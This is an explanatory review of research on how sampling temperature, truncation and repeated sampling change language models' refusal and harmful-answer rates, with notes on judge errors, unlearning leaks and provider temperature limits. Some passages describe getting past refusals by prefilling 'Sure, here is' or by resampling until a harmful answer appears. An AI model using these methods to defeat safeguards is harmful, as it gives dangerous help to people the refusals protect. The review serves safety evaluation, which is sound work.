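On average, the refusal rate for harmful prompts fell by 3.5 points, less than half the loss implied by the preservation score, because new refusals offset some of the lost ones. Gemma 4 12B, for example, lost about 4.5% of its refusals at T = 2, which alone would have lowered its refusal rate on harmful prompts from 79.2% to about 75.7%. The actual rate was 78.3%, so the model must have refused roughly one in eight of the harmful prompts that it had not refused under greedy decoding.

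The two largest drops have different causes. Gemma 4 E4B refused fewer harmful prompts and answered more harmless ones, so the higher temperature made it more willing to answer in general. Qwen3.8 did worse on both kinds of prompt. Up to 7% of its answers on WildJailbreak were garbled, the highest share for any model, and this probably explains much of its apparent loss of safety.

Even a coherent answer to a harmful prompt can be harmless, for instance if it gives only general information. The researchers checked both coherence and harm for one group of 31 prompts, whose greedy answers opened with an offer of help and then declined. At T = 2, the sampled answers were coherent and did not refuse in 104 of 310 cases, but the judges rated only 31 of the 310 harmful. The group is too small and unusual to give a general rate.

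Prompts that a model answered harmlessly under greedy decoding seldom drew harmful answers when sampled at T = 2. The share of harmful answers ranged from 0.72% (Qwen3.5) to 1.40% (Llama 3.1). Howard and colleagues report this rate only for T = 2, so some of it may be due to sampling itself rather than the higher temperature.

The judges also make errors. Three of the researchers labelled 50 answers by hand, half of which the judges had labelled refusals. The judges agreed with the human majority on 45. They labelled the other five refusals, while most of the humans labelled them attempts to answer. The human majority therefore rejected a fifth of the judges' refusal labels, though never unanimously. Real refusal rates may therefore be somewhat lower than the tables show, both under greedy decoding and at T = 2.

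### Why refusals survive a changed opening

Whether a model refuses depends heavily on how its answer begins. Howard and colleagues cite *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, a 2025 paper by Qi, Panda and colleagues, for the finding that safety training mainly shapes the first few tokens. An answer that begins with an apology will probably go on to decline, while one that begins with "Sure" will probably go on to help.

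A simple way to test this is to write the start of the model's answer for it. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) did this in *SORRY-Bench*, a benchmark of 440 unsafe instructions on 44 topics. They measured the fulfilment rate, the share of instructions for which the answer gives substantial help. When they made each answer start with "Sure, here is", the rate rose from 12% to 70% for Llama 2 70B and from 22% to 76% for Llama 3 8B, but only from 18% to 37% for Gemma 7B.

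On this account, a high temperature looks dangerous, because it makes an unusual opening more likely. Howard and colleagues examined the openings of Qwen2.5 7B, whose refusals are very uniform. Of its 91 greedy refusals on JailbreakBench's harmful prompts, 87 began "I'm sorry, but I". At T = 2, 43% of the sampled answers to the 91 prompts departed from the greedy opening within four tokens. They split into two groups:

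- 19% of all samples still began with a known refusal phrase, but a different one.
- 24% of all samples no longer matched any known refusal phrase.

Most of the second group must also have been refusals, because the same model lost under 7% of its refusals on JailbreakBench at T = 2 in the main test. An answer can decline without a standard phrase, for example by calling the request illegal or describing the assistant's purpose.

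A larger sample shows the same shift. The researchers sorted 10,190 Qwen2.5 answers at each temperature, all to harmful prompts that the model had refused under greedy decoding.

| Form of answer | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal with a standard opening | 72.5% | 61.7% | 47.3% |
| Refusal with a softer phrase, such as "I must emphasize" | 12.9% | 19.0% | 23.1% |
| Acknowledgement, then a refusal | 3.7% | 4.0% | 3.6% |
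| Refusal that only the judges recognized | 6.5% | 9.2% | 18.5% |
| Coherent answer that is not a refusal | 4.3% | 5.6% | 6.2% |
| Garbled or unclear | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.2% |

Standard refusal openings fell by 25 points between T = 1 and T = 2, while coherent non-refusals rose by only 2 points. A study that searched for these openings and counted every other answer as compliance would have reported a large drop in safety.

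The example calculation with whole-answer probabilities suggested that a model with a single stock refusal would be especially easy to undermine. At higher temperatures, Qwen2.5 did use its stock refusal less often, but it mostly gave other refusals instead, which the example had left out. A tuned model can refuse in many ways, and a higher temperature makes these other refusals more likely along with the harmful answers.

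Evidence also suggests that the tendency to refuse exists before the first word. Howard and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity at the last token of the prompt. In all seven models, it predicted whether the greedy answer would be a refusal with a score of at least 0.992, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If the prompt itself makes the model more likely to refuse, it may continue to do so at later tokens even after sampling has changed the first few. However, the classifier shows only that the internal activity contains information about whether the model will refuse, not that this information causes the refusal.

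Refusal-related activity inside the model did weaken somewhat at T = 2. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's activity into many individual features, and selected features that were more active in refusals. One late-layer feature was active at 56% of the first four positions when a T = 2 sample repeated the greedy opening, but at only 26% when the sample used a different known refusal phrase. Comparable features unrelated to refusal did not become less active at T = 2.

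This could mean that the reworded refusals are more fragile, or that the feature tracks the words "I'm sorry" more than the intention to decline. The feature's automatically generated description, which includes "refusal-style wording", is consistent with the second explanation. All of these internal measurements come from a single 7-billion-parameter model.

### Between greedy decoding and T = 1

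Most ordinary use is at or below T = 1. Xie and colleagues ran their benchmark mainly at T = 0.7 and repeated it with greedy decoding on six models.

| Model | Fulfilment rate, greedy | Fulfilment rate, T = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 23% | 22% |
| Llama 3 70B | 36% | 35% |
| Gemma 7B | 21% | 18% |
| Vicuna 7B | 37% | 32% |
| Mistral 7B | 65% | 67% |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 65% | 68% |

Four models were slightly safer at T = 0.7 and two were slightly less safe. Xie and colleagues conclude that the choice of temperature makes no significant difference, and their results support this. The largest gap is five points, for Vicuna, and it falls to two if we use the 35% they report for the same model elsewhere in the paper.

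All six models also moved in the opposite direction from what temperature alone should produce, which suggests that the small differences are noise. A higher temperature brings the probabilities of refusing and helping closer together. If a model favors refusing on some prompts about as strongly as it favors helping on others, then a model that mostly refuses should help more often at T = 0.7, and one that mostly helps should refuse more often.

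In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) used the same benchmark and did find an effect in one family. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on ordinary instruction data with no safety examples, five times for each combination of model and dataset. They tested the resulting models at T = 0 and at T = 0.7 with min-p.

The average fulfilment rate of the Llama versions was always higher at T = 0.7. Fraser and colleagues call the increase small but consistent, and the ranges for the five training runs overlap. Temperature had no discernible effect on the Mistral versions.

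This may not be due to the model family. The Llama model was also seven times smaller, and the two Llama 3 models in the SORRY-Bench comparison, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, showed no such increase. It seems more likely that the further training had weakened the small model's refusals until, on many prompts, it was about as likely to comply as to refuse, so even modest randomness could change the answer. Fraser and colleagues did not measure the underlying probabilities, so this is a guess.

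The paper describes both starting models as instruction-tuned, but it appears to link to the versions that Meta and Mistral AI released without instruction tuning. The result may therefore be weak evidence about models whose developers trained them to refuse.

### Six ways of tuning one model

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) trained the same supervised fine-tuned version of LLaMA 7B with four preference methods: PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO. KTO trains on answers marked individually as good or bad. ORPO adds a preference term to supervised fine-tuning and needs no reference model. They also tested best-of-16, which samples 16 answers from the supervised model and returns the one that a reward model scores highest.

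The table shows the share of harmful prompts for which the model gave inappropriate or dangerous information. The first test set resembles the safety training data, and the other two come from different sources.

| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF, T = 0.1 | PKU-SafeRLHF, T = 1 | BeaverTails, T = 0.1 | BeaverTails, T = 1 | DataAdvisor, T = 0.1 | DataAdvisor, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 17.4% | 19.5% | 57.9% | 58.1% | 91.4% | 91.3% |
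| DPO | 1.9% | 1.5% | 12.6% | 11.0% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| PPO | 6.1% | 5.2% | 18.0% | 17.9% | 0.4% | 2.0% |
| ORPO | 7.4% | 8.5% | 39.0% | 41.6% | 50.1% | 45.8% |
| KTO | 4.5% | 4.0% | 31.2% | 28.6% | 37.1% | 34.3% |
| Best-of-16 | 13.3% | 8.0% | 54.0% | 45.3% | 88.1% | 73.9% |

The rate rose in 5 of the 18 comparisons, never by more than 2.6 points, and fell in the other 13. Best-of-16 improved the most, by 5 to 14 points. At T = 0.1 its 16 candidates are probably almost identical, so the reward model has little to choose from. At T = 1 they are more likely to include a refusal.

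The tuning method mattered far more than the temperature. At T = 1, the DPO version answered 2.4% of the DataAdvisor prompts and the ORPO version answered 45.8%. The researchers had kept safety examples out of the supervised stage, which probably made the difference between methods larger than usual.

Diversity rose with every method as the temperature went from 0.1 to 1, but every method except ORPO still gave answers less varied in meaning at T = 1 than supervised tuning alone. The results therefore don't fully support Janiak and colleagues' conclusion that adjusting the temperature can largely offset the effect of alignment on diversity. Moving from 0.1 to 1 also only removes an artificial sharpening of the model's probabilities, so it restores the tuned model's own variety but not the variety lost in tuning.

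Nevertheless, this study found that setting T = 0.1 made these models' answers less varied but hardly any safer. That is the most encouraging result for anyone who now uses a very low temperature as a safety measure.

### How far training moves the harmful rate

In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether an answer to a mathematics or coding problem is correct. They tested Qwen2.5 models on five sets of harmful prompts before and after this training, with temperature fixed at 0.6 and top-k at 40.

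The share of harmful answers fell by 3 percentage points on average, but it rose by 25 points in models that other developers had fine-tuned on worked solutions to reasoning problems.

The difference fits the formula for the optimum, in which the odds between two answers with equal rewards stay the same. There is no obvious reason for a reward for correct mathematics to be higher when the model helps with a crime than when it refuses. Cho and colleagues prove that if success and safety are statistically independent across the model's possible lines of reasoning, the optimum has the same safety rate as the starting model. If they are not independent, the covariance between safety and the exponentiated reward limits how much the safety rate can change.

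The average combines rises and falls, and a large fall in a model that starts out unsafe can cancel moderate rises in others. On the largest set of prompts, the harmful rate of the 32-billion-parameter model rose from 10% to 16% after training with verifiable rewards. Supervised training raised it to 28% in one case and 50% in another. The rate for a 7-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics fell from 63% to 53% or 38%, depending on the training algorithm.

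Because the temperature stayed at 0.6, these results cannot show whether the safer training also makes refusals more stable at higher temperatures. Differences in training moved the harmful rate by tens of percentage points, while the temperature changes in the other studies mostly moved it by less than five. Even the random seed used in training can matter more than the temperature. Five training runs of Fraser and colleagues' Llama model that differed only in random seed had fulfilment rates from 73% to 82% at T = 0.7 after four passes through one dataset. Comparing two studies that used different models and different temperatures therefore reveals almost nothing about the effect of temperature.

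### Temperature range and truncation

Much of the apparent disagreement between experiments comes from the range of temperatures they tested. Suppose a model's first token begins a refusal 99% of the time at T = 1 and a compliant answer the other 1%. The compliant opening then appears about once in 700 samples at T = 0.7 and about once in 11 at T = 2. Tests that stop at 0.7 or 1 can detect a change only on prompts where refusal and compliance are already nearly equally likely, and on those prompts sampling also turns some compliant answers into refusals. Howard and colleagues' results are consistent with this, showing a small loss at T = 1 and a clearer one at T = 2.

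Truncation can then remove some of the risk. In the same example at T = 2, the refusal opening has a 91% probability and the compliant one 9%. If the program truncates after applying the temperature, top-p at 0.8 keeps only the refusal, because its probability alone exceeds 80%. P-less sampling also keeps only the refusal. Top-p at 0.95 keeps both, so the model complies about once in 11 tries.

The seven-model results are only partly consistent with this. From T = 1 to T = 2, the two models with top-p at 0.8 lost 3 to 4 points of preservation, while Qwen3.8, with top-p at 0.95, lost 9. But two of the three Gemma models also used 0.95 and lost 3 points or less, and Llama lost 7 with p-less sampling. Each model had one fixed truncation setting, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of truncation from that of the model. Testing one model with several truncation settings at the same high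 temperature would separate them.

In a trial run, Howard and colleagues used Llama 3.1 with only its default truncation, top-p at 0.9, which was not enough at high temperatures. The detector flagged 70.5% of the answers as garbled at T = 1.5 and 99.97% at T = 2, so they switched to p-less sampling.

Whether a model that produces nonsense counts as safe depends on the scoring rule. SORRY-Bench counts nonsense as a refusal because it gives no help. For example, when Xie and colleagues encoded their instructions in Morse code, the fulfilment rate of Mistral 7B fell from 67% to 2%, largely because the model could not understand them. This rule hardly affects a comparison of greedy decoding with T = 0.7, where text stays readable. At T = 2, it would give the untruncated Llama an almost perfect safety score, while greedy-refusal preservation would show that the model had lost nearly every refusal.

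## Repeated sampling: why the same model can look safe once and unsafe over many tries

A model that refuses a prompt once may still answer it on a later try, and someone who wants a harmful answer needs the model to give it only once. In Howard and colleagues' tests, 14.5% to 38.2% of the refused prompts got at least one non-refusal in ten tries.

### Two ways to count the same failures

Suppose a model's answer to a given prompt is harmful with probability p. If K answers are independent, all of them are harmless with probability (1 − p)^K, so the chance of at least one harmful answer is

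1 − (1 − p)^K

The any-of-K harmful rate averages this figure over all the prompts, while the single-sample harmful rate averages p itself.

Two models can have the same failure rate on a single try but very different rates over many tries. Suppose one model always fails on 20 of 100 test prompts and never on the other 80, while a second has a 20% chance of failing on each try at any prompt. Both have a single-sample failure rate of 20%. With 50 tries per prompt, the first model still fails on 20% of the prompts, but the second fails at least once on nearly all of them.

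These two models give the lowest and highest any-of-K rates possible for a given single-sample rate. The any-of-K rate is lowest when all the risk is concentrated in a few prompts and highest when it is spread equally across every prompt. The table gives the highest possible values.

| Single-sample rate | Any of 10 | Any of 50 | Any of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | nearly 100% |
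| 5% | 40% | 92% | nearly 100% |
| 20% | 89% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

If a service answers a million harmful requests once each, the expected number of harmful answers is a million times the single-sample rate, however the risk is distributed across those requests. The any-of-K rate applies when someone can repeat a request and needs only one harmful answer.

### How a higher temperature spreads the risk

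The square-root rule shows how temperature could raise one rate without raising the other. For example, a model might comply 99% of the time on 20 of 100 harmful prompts and once in 10,000 tries on the other 80. For simplicity, this example treats each answer as a single choice between refusing and complying.

| | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of complying, 20 prompts | 99% | 91% |
| Chance of complying, 80 prompts | 0.01% | 1% |
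| Single-sample harmful rate | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| Any-of-50 harmful rate | 20.4% | 51% |

The higher temperature makes the model refuse the first 20 prompts slightly more often, which more than offsets the added risk on the other 80, so the average risk on a single try falls. But over 50 tries, a 1% chance of an unsafe response per try becomes a 39% chance of at least one, so the any-of-50 rate more than doubles.

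Yangsibo Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that changing the decoding settings greatly increased harmful output from open models. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined how much of such an increase comes from counting a prompt as a failure if any of its many answers is harmful. They collected 49 answers to each of 100 prompts under each decoding setting, from two Llama 2 chat models. From the same answers, they calculated both the failure rate for a single answer and the rate of at least one failure among many.

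For the 13-billion-parameter model, the single-sample rate of harmful answers stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures (up to T = 2). The rate of getting at least one harmful answer in 49 samples rose with higher temperature and looser truncation. The chance of a harmful answer fell for many prompts, but for more prompts it rose from practically zero to slightly above zero.

Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that the decoding setting raises the measured rate only in combination with the any-of-K count. Their results support this better for the larger model than for the 7-billion-parameter one, whose single-sample rate rose more clearly with temperature. Some of the smaller model's added risk was therefore present even in a single answer.

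The choice of prompts also affects the result. On another research group's set of 160 prompts, the smaller model had an any-of-50 rate of 83% at T = 2. Many of those prompts were hardly harmful, such as one asking how adult websites' paid subscriptions work. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten prompts on political activities with the OpenAI policy they were meant to violate. Answering would clearly violate the policy for one prompt and clearly comply with it for two, while the other seven were borderline. A model can reasonably answer a borderline prompt some of the time, but the any-of-50 rate counts even one such answer in 50 samples as a failure.

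### How often a verdict changes

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four open models on 876 harmful prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times at each of four temperatures, without truncation. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or compliance. The table shows the flip rate, the share of prompts whose five answers did not all get the same label.

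| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% | 13.9% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% | 16.8% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% | 19.4% |

The average flip rate more than doubled between T = 0 and T = 1, but the effect on a typical answer was small. The average share of a prompt's answers that had the most common label fell from 97.7% to 94.2%. Kendall's W, a measure of effect size that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.038. The flip rate shows a larger change because a prompt counts as flipped if even one answer in five has a different label.

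Many flips are also harmless. The flip rate across all 20 answers to a prompt averaged 24.9%, but it dropped to 11.4% when Larsen counted partial help as refusal.

By a rough calculation from Larsen's tables, about 6% of all answers complied, while at least one of 20 answers complied for 13% of the combinations of prompt and model. If every prompt had carried the same risk, the second figure would have been about 70%, so most of the risk came from a minority of prompts. Requests for copyrighted text got the least consistent answers. For 89% of the 112 such prompts, fewer than 16 of the 20 answers agreed, compared with none of the 15 prompts about self-harm.

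Compliance was lowest at T = 1, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests that text sampled at higher temperatures may be less coherent and so fail to engage with the request. Howard and colleagues found very few garbled answers from Qwen2.5 at T = 1, but they used truncation. Sampling may also have lowered compliance by turning some compliant answers into refusals on closely balanced prompts.

Even at T = 0, a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Small rounding differences on the chips can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and the texts then diverge. Llama gave identical text all five times on 73% of prompts, and Qwen2.5 on only 18%.

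Larsen also estimated how many answers a tester needs for a reliable verdict on Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows how often the label of one answer, or the majority label of three, matched the majority label of all five answers at the same temperature.

| Temperature | One answer | Three answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1 | 90.3% | 94.8% |

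For agreement above 97%, Larsen recommends one answer at T = 0, three at low temperatures, all five at 0.7 or 1, and ten when pooling all temperatures. These numbers are probably too low, because the comparison treats the five answers as the truth. Using all five therefore gives 100% agreement automatically, which cannot show that five are enough.

A majority verdict also describes only typical behaviour. If a model complies in two of five tries, the majority label is refusal. More samples make that label more certain, but it still leaves out the two failures.

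The single-sample failure rate still changes little with temperature when many more answers are collected per prompt. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, collected 100 answers to each prompt at each temperature from one small model. The failure rate rose from 5.5% at T = 0 to 6.8% at T = 0.7 and 7.6% at T = 1. An earlier account of the same method, *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), counts garbled and unclassifiable answers as failures, so part of the two-point rise may not come from harmful answers. It also cautions that repeated answers from a deployed service may not be fully independent, although the formula assumes they are.

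### Reasoning models over five tries

*SAFECHAIN* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reported both kinds of measure for 12 reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before the final answer. Each model was given 60 direct requests from the StrongReject benchmark and 50 disguised ones from WildJailbreak. It answered each prompt five times at its default settings, with temperatures from 0.6 to 1. For seven of the models, the table shows the share of answers that were safe and the share of prompts for which all five answers were safe.

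| Model | StrongReject, safe answers | StrongReject, all five safe | WildJailbreak, safe answers | WildJailbreak, all five safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 35.3% | 15.0% | 48.4% | 28.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 58.0% | 26.7% | 60.0% | 42.0% |
| Sky-T1 32B | 53.0% | 33.3% | 52.4% | 36.0% |
| Kimi k1.5 | 72.7% | 41.7% | 47.2% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 88.0% | 76.7% | 54.8% | 44.0% |
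| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.7% | 78.3% | 72.4% | 56.0% |
| QwQ 32B | 97.0% | 93.3% | 66.4% | 46.0% |

The two measures can rank models differently. On StrongReject, the 14-billion-parameter R1 model gave more safe answers than Sky-T1 but was safe all five times on fewer prompts. DeepSeek-R1 gave unsafe answers 6.3% of the time and Gemini 12.0%, but they failed at least once on almost the same number of prompts, 13 and 14 out of 60. On the prompts where it failed, Gemini gave an average of about 2.6 unsafe answers out of five, compared with about 1.5 for DeepSeek-R1. With so few prompts, some of these differences could be due to chance.

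Jiang and colleagues also varied the sampling settings for two R1 models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Safety declined as the temperature rose to 1.2. For the smaller model, the share of prompts with five safe answers fell from 30% to under 20%. Changing top-p or top-k made little difference.

This is a bigger change than most single-sample studies found over a similar range, partly because a single unsafe answer among five counts as a failure. These models also started out giving unsafe answers about half the time or more, and that starting point may matter, as it may have for Fraser and colleagues' small Llama model.

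The scores cover the chain of thought as well as the final answer. When Jiang and colleagues judged the two parts separately for DeepSeek's models on StrongReject, 22% of responses combined unsafe reasoning with a safe answer. The scores may therefore overstate the risk for a service that hides the reasoning from users.

### How many harmless answers rule out a failure

A test that finds no harmful answer may simply have stopped too early. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, therefore report an upper limit on the failure rate instead of only the rate observed. They use the Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard statistical formula that turns the number of failures in n answers into a limit that the true p stays below with a chosen confidence. If none of the n answers is harmful, the limit at 95% confidence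 is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The last column applies the any-of-K formula to this limit.

| Answers, none harmful | Upper limit on p | Upper limit on any of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | nearly 100% |
| 20 | 14% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 78% |
| 1,024 | 0.3% | 14% |

A model that gives five harmless answers could still fail almost half the time. Even 100 harmless answers are weak evidence that someone who tries 50 times won't get a harmful one.

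Scholten and colleagues tested three small models on the 100 harmful behaviours in JailbreakBench. The models generally looked robust under greedy decoding, but not when judged by the upper limits from sampling. For each model, they also plotted 1,024 answers to a single prompt, which were more toxic on average than the greedy answer. These single-prompt results are consistent with the very small average change that Xie and colleagues found across 440 instructions, since opposite changes on different prompts can cancel out.

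When a test does find failures, putting the observed rate into the formula gives an any-of-K rate that is too low on average. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, give an unbiased alternative. If c of n answers are harmful and K is no larger than n, the estimate for that prompt is

1 − C(n − c, K) / C(n, K)

C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K answers from n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no harmful answer. With one harmful answer in 20 and K = 10, the estimate is 50%, because half of the choices of ten include that answer. Putting the observed 5% into the simple formula gives 40%.

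### Forgotten facts that reappear

Both papers are mainly about unlearning, which is further training to remove particular knowledge from a model. Like refusal training, unlearning can make an answer unlikely without making it impossible. Scholten and colleagues tested a Llama 2 model that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. The knowledge seemed to be gone under greedy decoding, but some of it appeared in sampled answers. For 38% of the questions, the upper limit on the chance of a correct answer was above 10%.

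Reisizadeh and colleagues measured how this grows with the number of tries. They trained a small Llama model on facts about invented authors, applied several unlearning methods and sampled 200 answers per question at T = 1 without truncation. The table shows the estimated chance that at least one of K answers contained the fact, according to an automatic scorer.

| Model | K = 1 | K = 8 | K = 128 |
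|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 29% | 64% | 89% |
| After NPO, an unlearning method | 21% | 48% | 75% |
| After BLUR-NPO, a later variant | 11% | 31% | 55% |
| Trained without these facts | 17% | 38% | 62% |
| After RULE, the paper's own method | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4% |

The model in the fourth row is a control that never saw the facts, yet it appeared to reveal 62% of them within 128 tries. It must have guessed correctly, or the scorer must have accepted wrong answers. Much of the rise in the other rows could have the same causes. The BLUR-NPO model scored lower than the control, but the NPO model scored higher, so NPO did leave some knowledge behind. The studies of harmful answers have no comparable control, so they can't separate real failures from false alarms in this way.

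Truncation mattered more than temperature in these tests. With top-p at 0.2, the scores hardly rose with more tries, even at T = 1. A top-p that low usually keeps only the most likely token, so the output is close to greedy decoding. Without truncation, the scores rose with more tries even at T = 0.2.

Scholten and colleagues found that a lower temperature reduced leaks of removed facts but also made answers to unrelated questions less varied. They instead trained the model to be more certain only on questions about the removed facts, and switched to greedy decoding when its average confidence was high. Reisizadeh and colleagues tested this training on a different model, without the switch to greedy decoding. The removed fact appeared within 128 tries 76% of the time, about as often as with NPO alone.

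### From a test set to millions of requests

A deployed model receives many different prompts as well as repeated ones. If prompt i has a failure probability p_i, the chance of at least one failure when the model answers n prompts once each is

1 − (1 − p_1) · (1 − p_2) · … · (1 − p_n)

If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing an unsafe response, trying each prompt once has a 63% chance of producing at least one unsafe response. Testers who tried any one of these prompts a thousand times would probably find none.

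Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures from a small test set. They estimate p for each test prompt, either by sampling or from the model's own probabilities for a specific harmful text. They then convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. Among the riskiest prompts, the score grows roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fit a line to the ten riskiest test prompts and extend it to forecast how risky the worst prompt in a much larger set would be.

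They tested this on Claude models, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict how risky the worst prompt would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast probability was within a factor of ten of the true one in 72% of cases. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the test prompts. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

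The method has two main limits. The larger sets were at most a thousand times the size of the test sets, which is still far smaller than real traffic. The forecasts also depend on users sending the same kinds of prompts as the testers, and a determined attacker may send different ones.

Jones and colleagues did not study how temperature changes the forecasts. By the square-root rule, a higher temperature increases the probability of the rarest failures by the largest factor, so a forecast made at one temperature should not be used at another.

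### How judge errors add up

The counts above mostly depend on automatic judges, and a judge's mistakes affect the two rates differently. If the true single-sample rate is α, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate is

(share of harmful answers caught) · α + (share of harmless answers wrongly flagged) · (1 − α)

In their example, two systems both have a true rate of harmful answers of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the judge catches 76% of the first system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, compared with 90% and 30% for the second. A comparison can therefore be unfair even when the judge is equally accurate on both systems.

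Repeated sampling magnifies the effect of a judge's false alarms. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer and the judge wrongly flags 1% of its answers at random. The measured rate of harmful answers is 1% with one sample per prompt, but the measured rate of prompts with at least one harmful answer in 50 samples is 39.5%. Missed harmful answers matter less, because a prompt that draws several harmful answers still counts as a failure if the judge flags one. The judge's errors may not be random, though. If it always misclassifies the same kind of refusal, it flags the same prompts on every try, and extra samples add fewer false alarms.

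Larsen measured some of this randomness using prompts that a model had answered with exactly the same text five times. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave the identical answers different labels for 9 of 154 such Qwen2.5 prompts and 1 of 643 Llama prompts. A second judge agreed with it on 89.1% of the Llama and Qwen2.5 answers, a chance-corrected agreement of 0.62. When Larsen kept only the answers on which both judges agreed, the flip rate for these two models fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. The drop does not measure judge error, because the discarded answers probably included many that really were borderline.

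For reasoning models, Jiang and colleagues compared four automatic ways of judging safety with human labels on 272 answers. Llama Guard, the Meta safety classifier they used for their main results, was right 88.2% of the time, two other classifiers about 81%, and a search for refusal phrases 70.2%. If Llama Guard had wrongly flagged a random 5% of a safe model's answers, that model would have been rated safe all five times on only 77% of prompts. QwQ's score of 93.3% on StrongReject suggests that the false alarm rate was below 5%, at least for QwQ's answers to those prompts.

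Temperature may change the judge's error rate as well as the model's behaviour. In an earlier study, one judge flagged answers that contained only special control tokens as harmful, until the researchers filtered them out. This weakness, like the tendency to overrate empty answers, could inflate the measured harm at high temperatures. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's accuracy separately for each system under test. In a temperature study, that would mean checking the judge against human labels at every temperature.

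## Deployed systems: the temperatures that providers allow and testers use

Most of the experiments so far used open models, whose users can choose any temperature. Users of the leading commercial models have much less choice. Chat apps such as ChatGPT offer no temperature control, and developers who access the models through a programming interface (API) can often use only T = 1.

### What the commercial APIs accept

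Anthropic removed the choice of temperature in April 2026 with Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic's *Class*, a reference page for its Ruby software library, gives older models a temperature range of 0 to 1 and a default of 1. Models released after Opus 4.6 return an error for any temperature other than 1. They also reject any top-k value and any top-p value below 0.99.

The same restriction applies to Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). In August 2026, Anthropic removed the temperature setting from its Python library. For its newest models, the *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave temperature out of their requests.

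Claude's upper limit was already 1, so the change removed only the lower temperatures, which developers had used to make answers more repeatable. Howard and colleagues found the clearest loss of refusals at T = 1.5 and T = 2, which the documented range never included. The restriction therefore seems unlikely to be a precaution against high temperatures.

OpenAI's API accepted temperatures from 0 to 2 for models such as GPT-4o, with a default of 1. The range is more limited for its reasoning models. A user reports in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, that GPT-5 mini rejected a temperature of 0.2 with a message that it supports only the default of 1. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 allows other temperatures only when the developer sets the reasoning effort to "none", which turns off the chain of thought. Fan and colleagues ran most of the models in their hallucination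 tests at T = 0, but under this rule they could not have done so for GPT-5.2, which they tested with reasoning.

Gemini 3, released in November 2025, accepts temperatures from 0 to 2, but Google strongly recommends keeping the default of 1 in its developer guide. That advice is specific to Gemini 3 and may not apply to later models.

| Model | Temperatures accepted | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and older | 0 to 1 | 1 |
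| Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 | 1 only | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | developers should omit the setting | fixed by Anthropic |
| GPT-4o | 0 to 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 1 only | 1 |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | adjustable only with reasoning off | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | 0 to 2, but Google advises 1 | 1 |

Some older Claude models also prevent developers from setting temperature and top-p together. AWS's *Request and Response*, a guide to using Claude through Amazon's cloud, gives this rule for Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's *Release Notes* (2025) give the same rule for Opus 4.1, which the company has since retired.

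### The reasons providers give

According to Google's guide, Gemini 3's reasoning works best at the default temperature, and lower values may cause looping or worse results on difficult mathematics. This is the opposite of the usual advice to lower the temperature for reliability. Roig's tests of open models support the concern about looping, since runaway answers were most common at T = 0.

Anthropic announced the restriction in its release notes without giving a reason. According to AI Beat (2026), a technology blog, the company considers these parameters a poor way to control a model's behaviour and thinks prompting is more reliable. This second-hand account is plausible, because changing the temperature had little effect on factual accuracy in most of the hallucination experiments.

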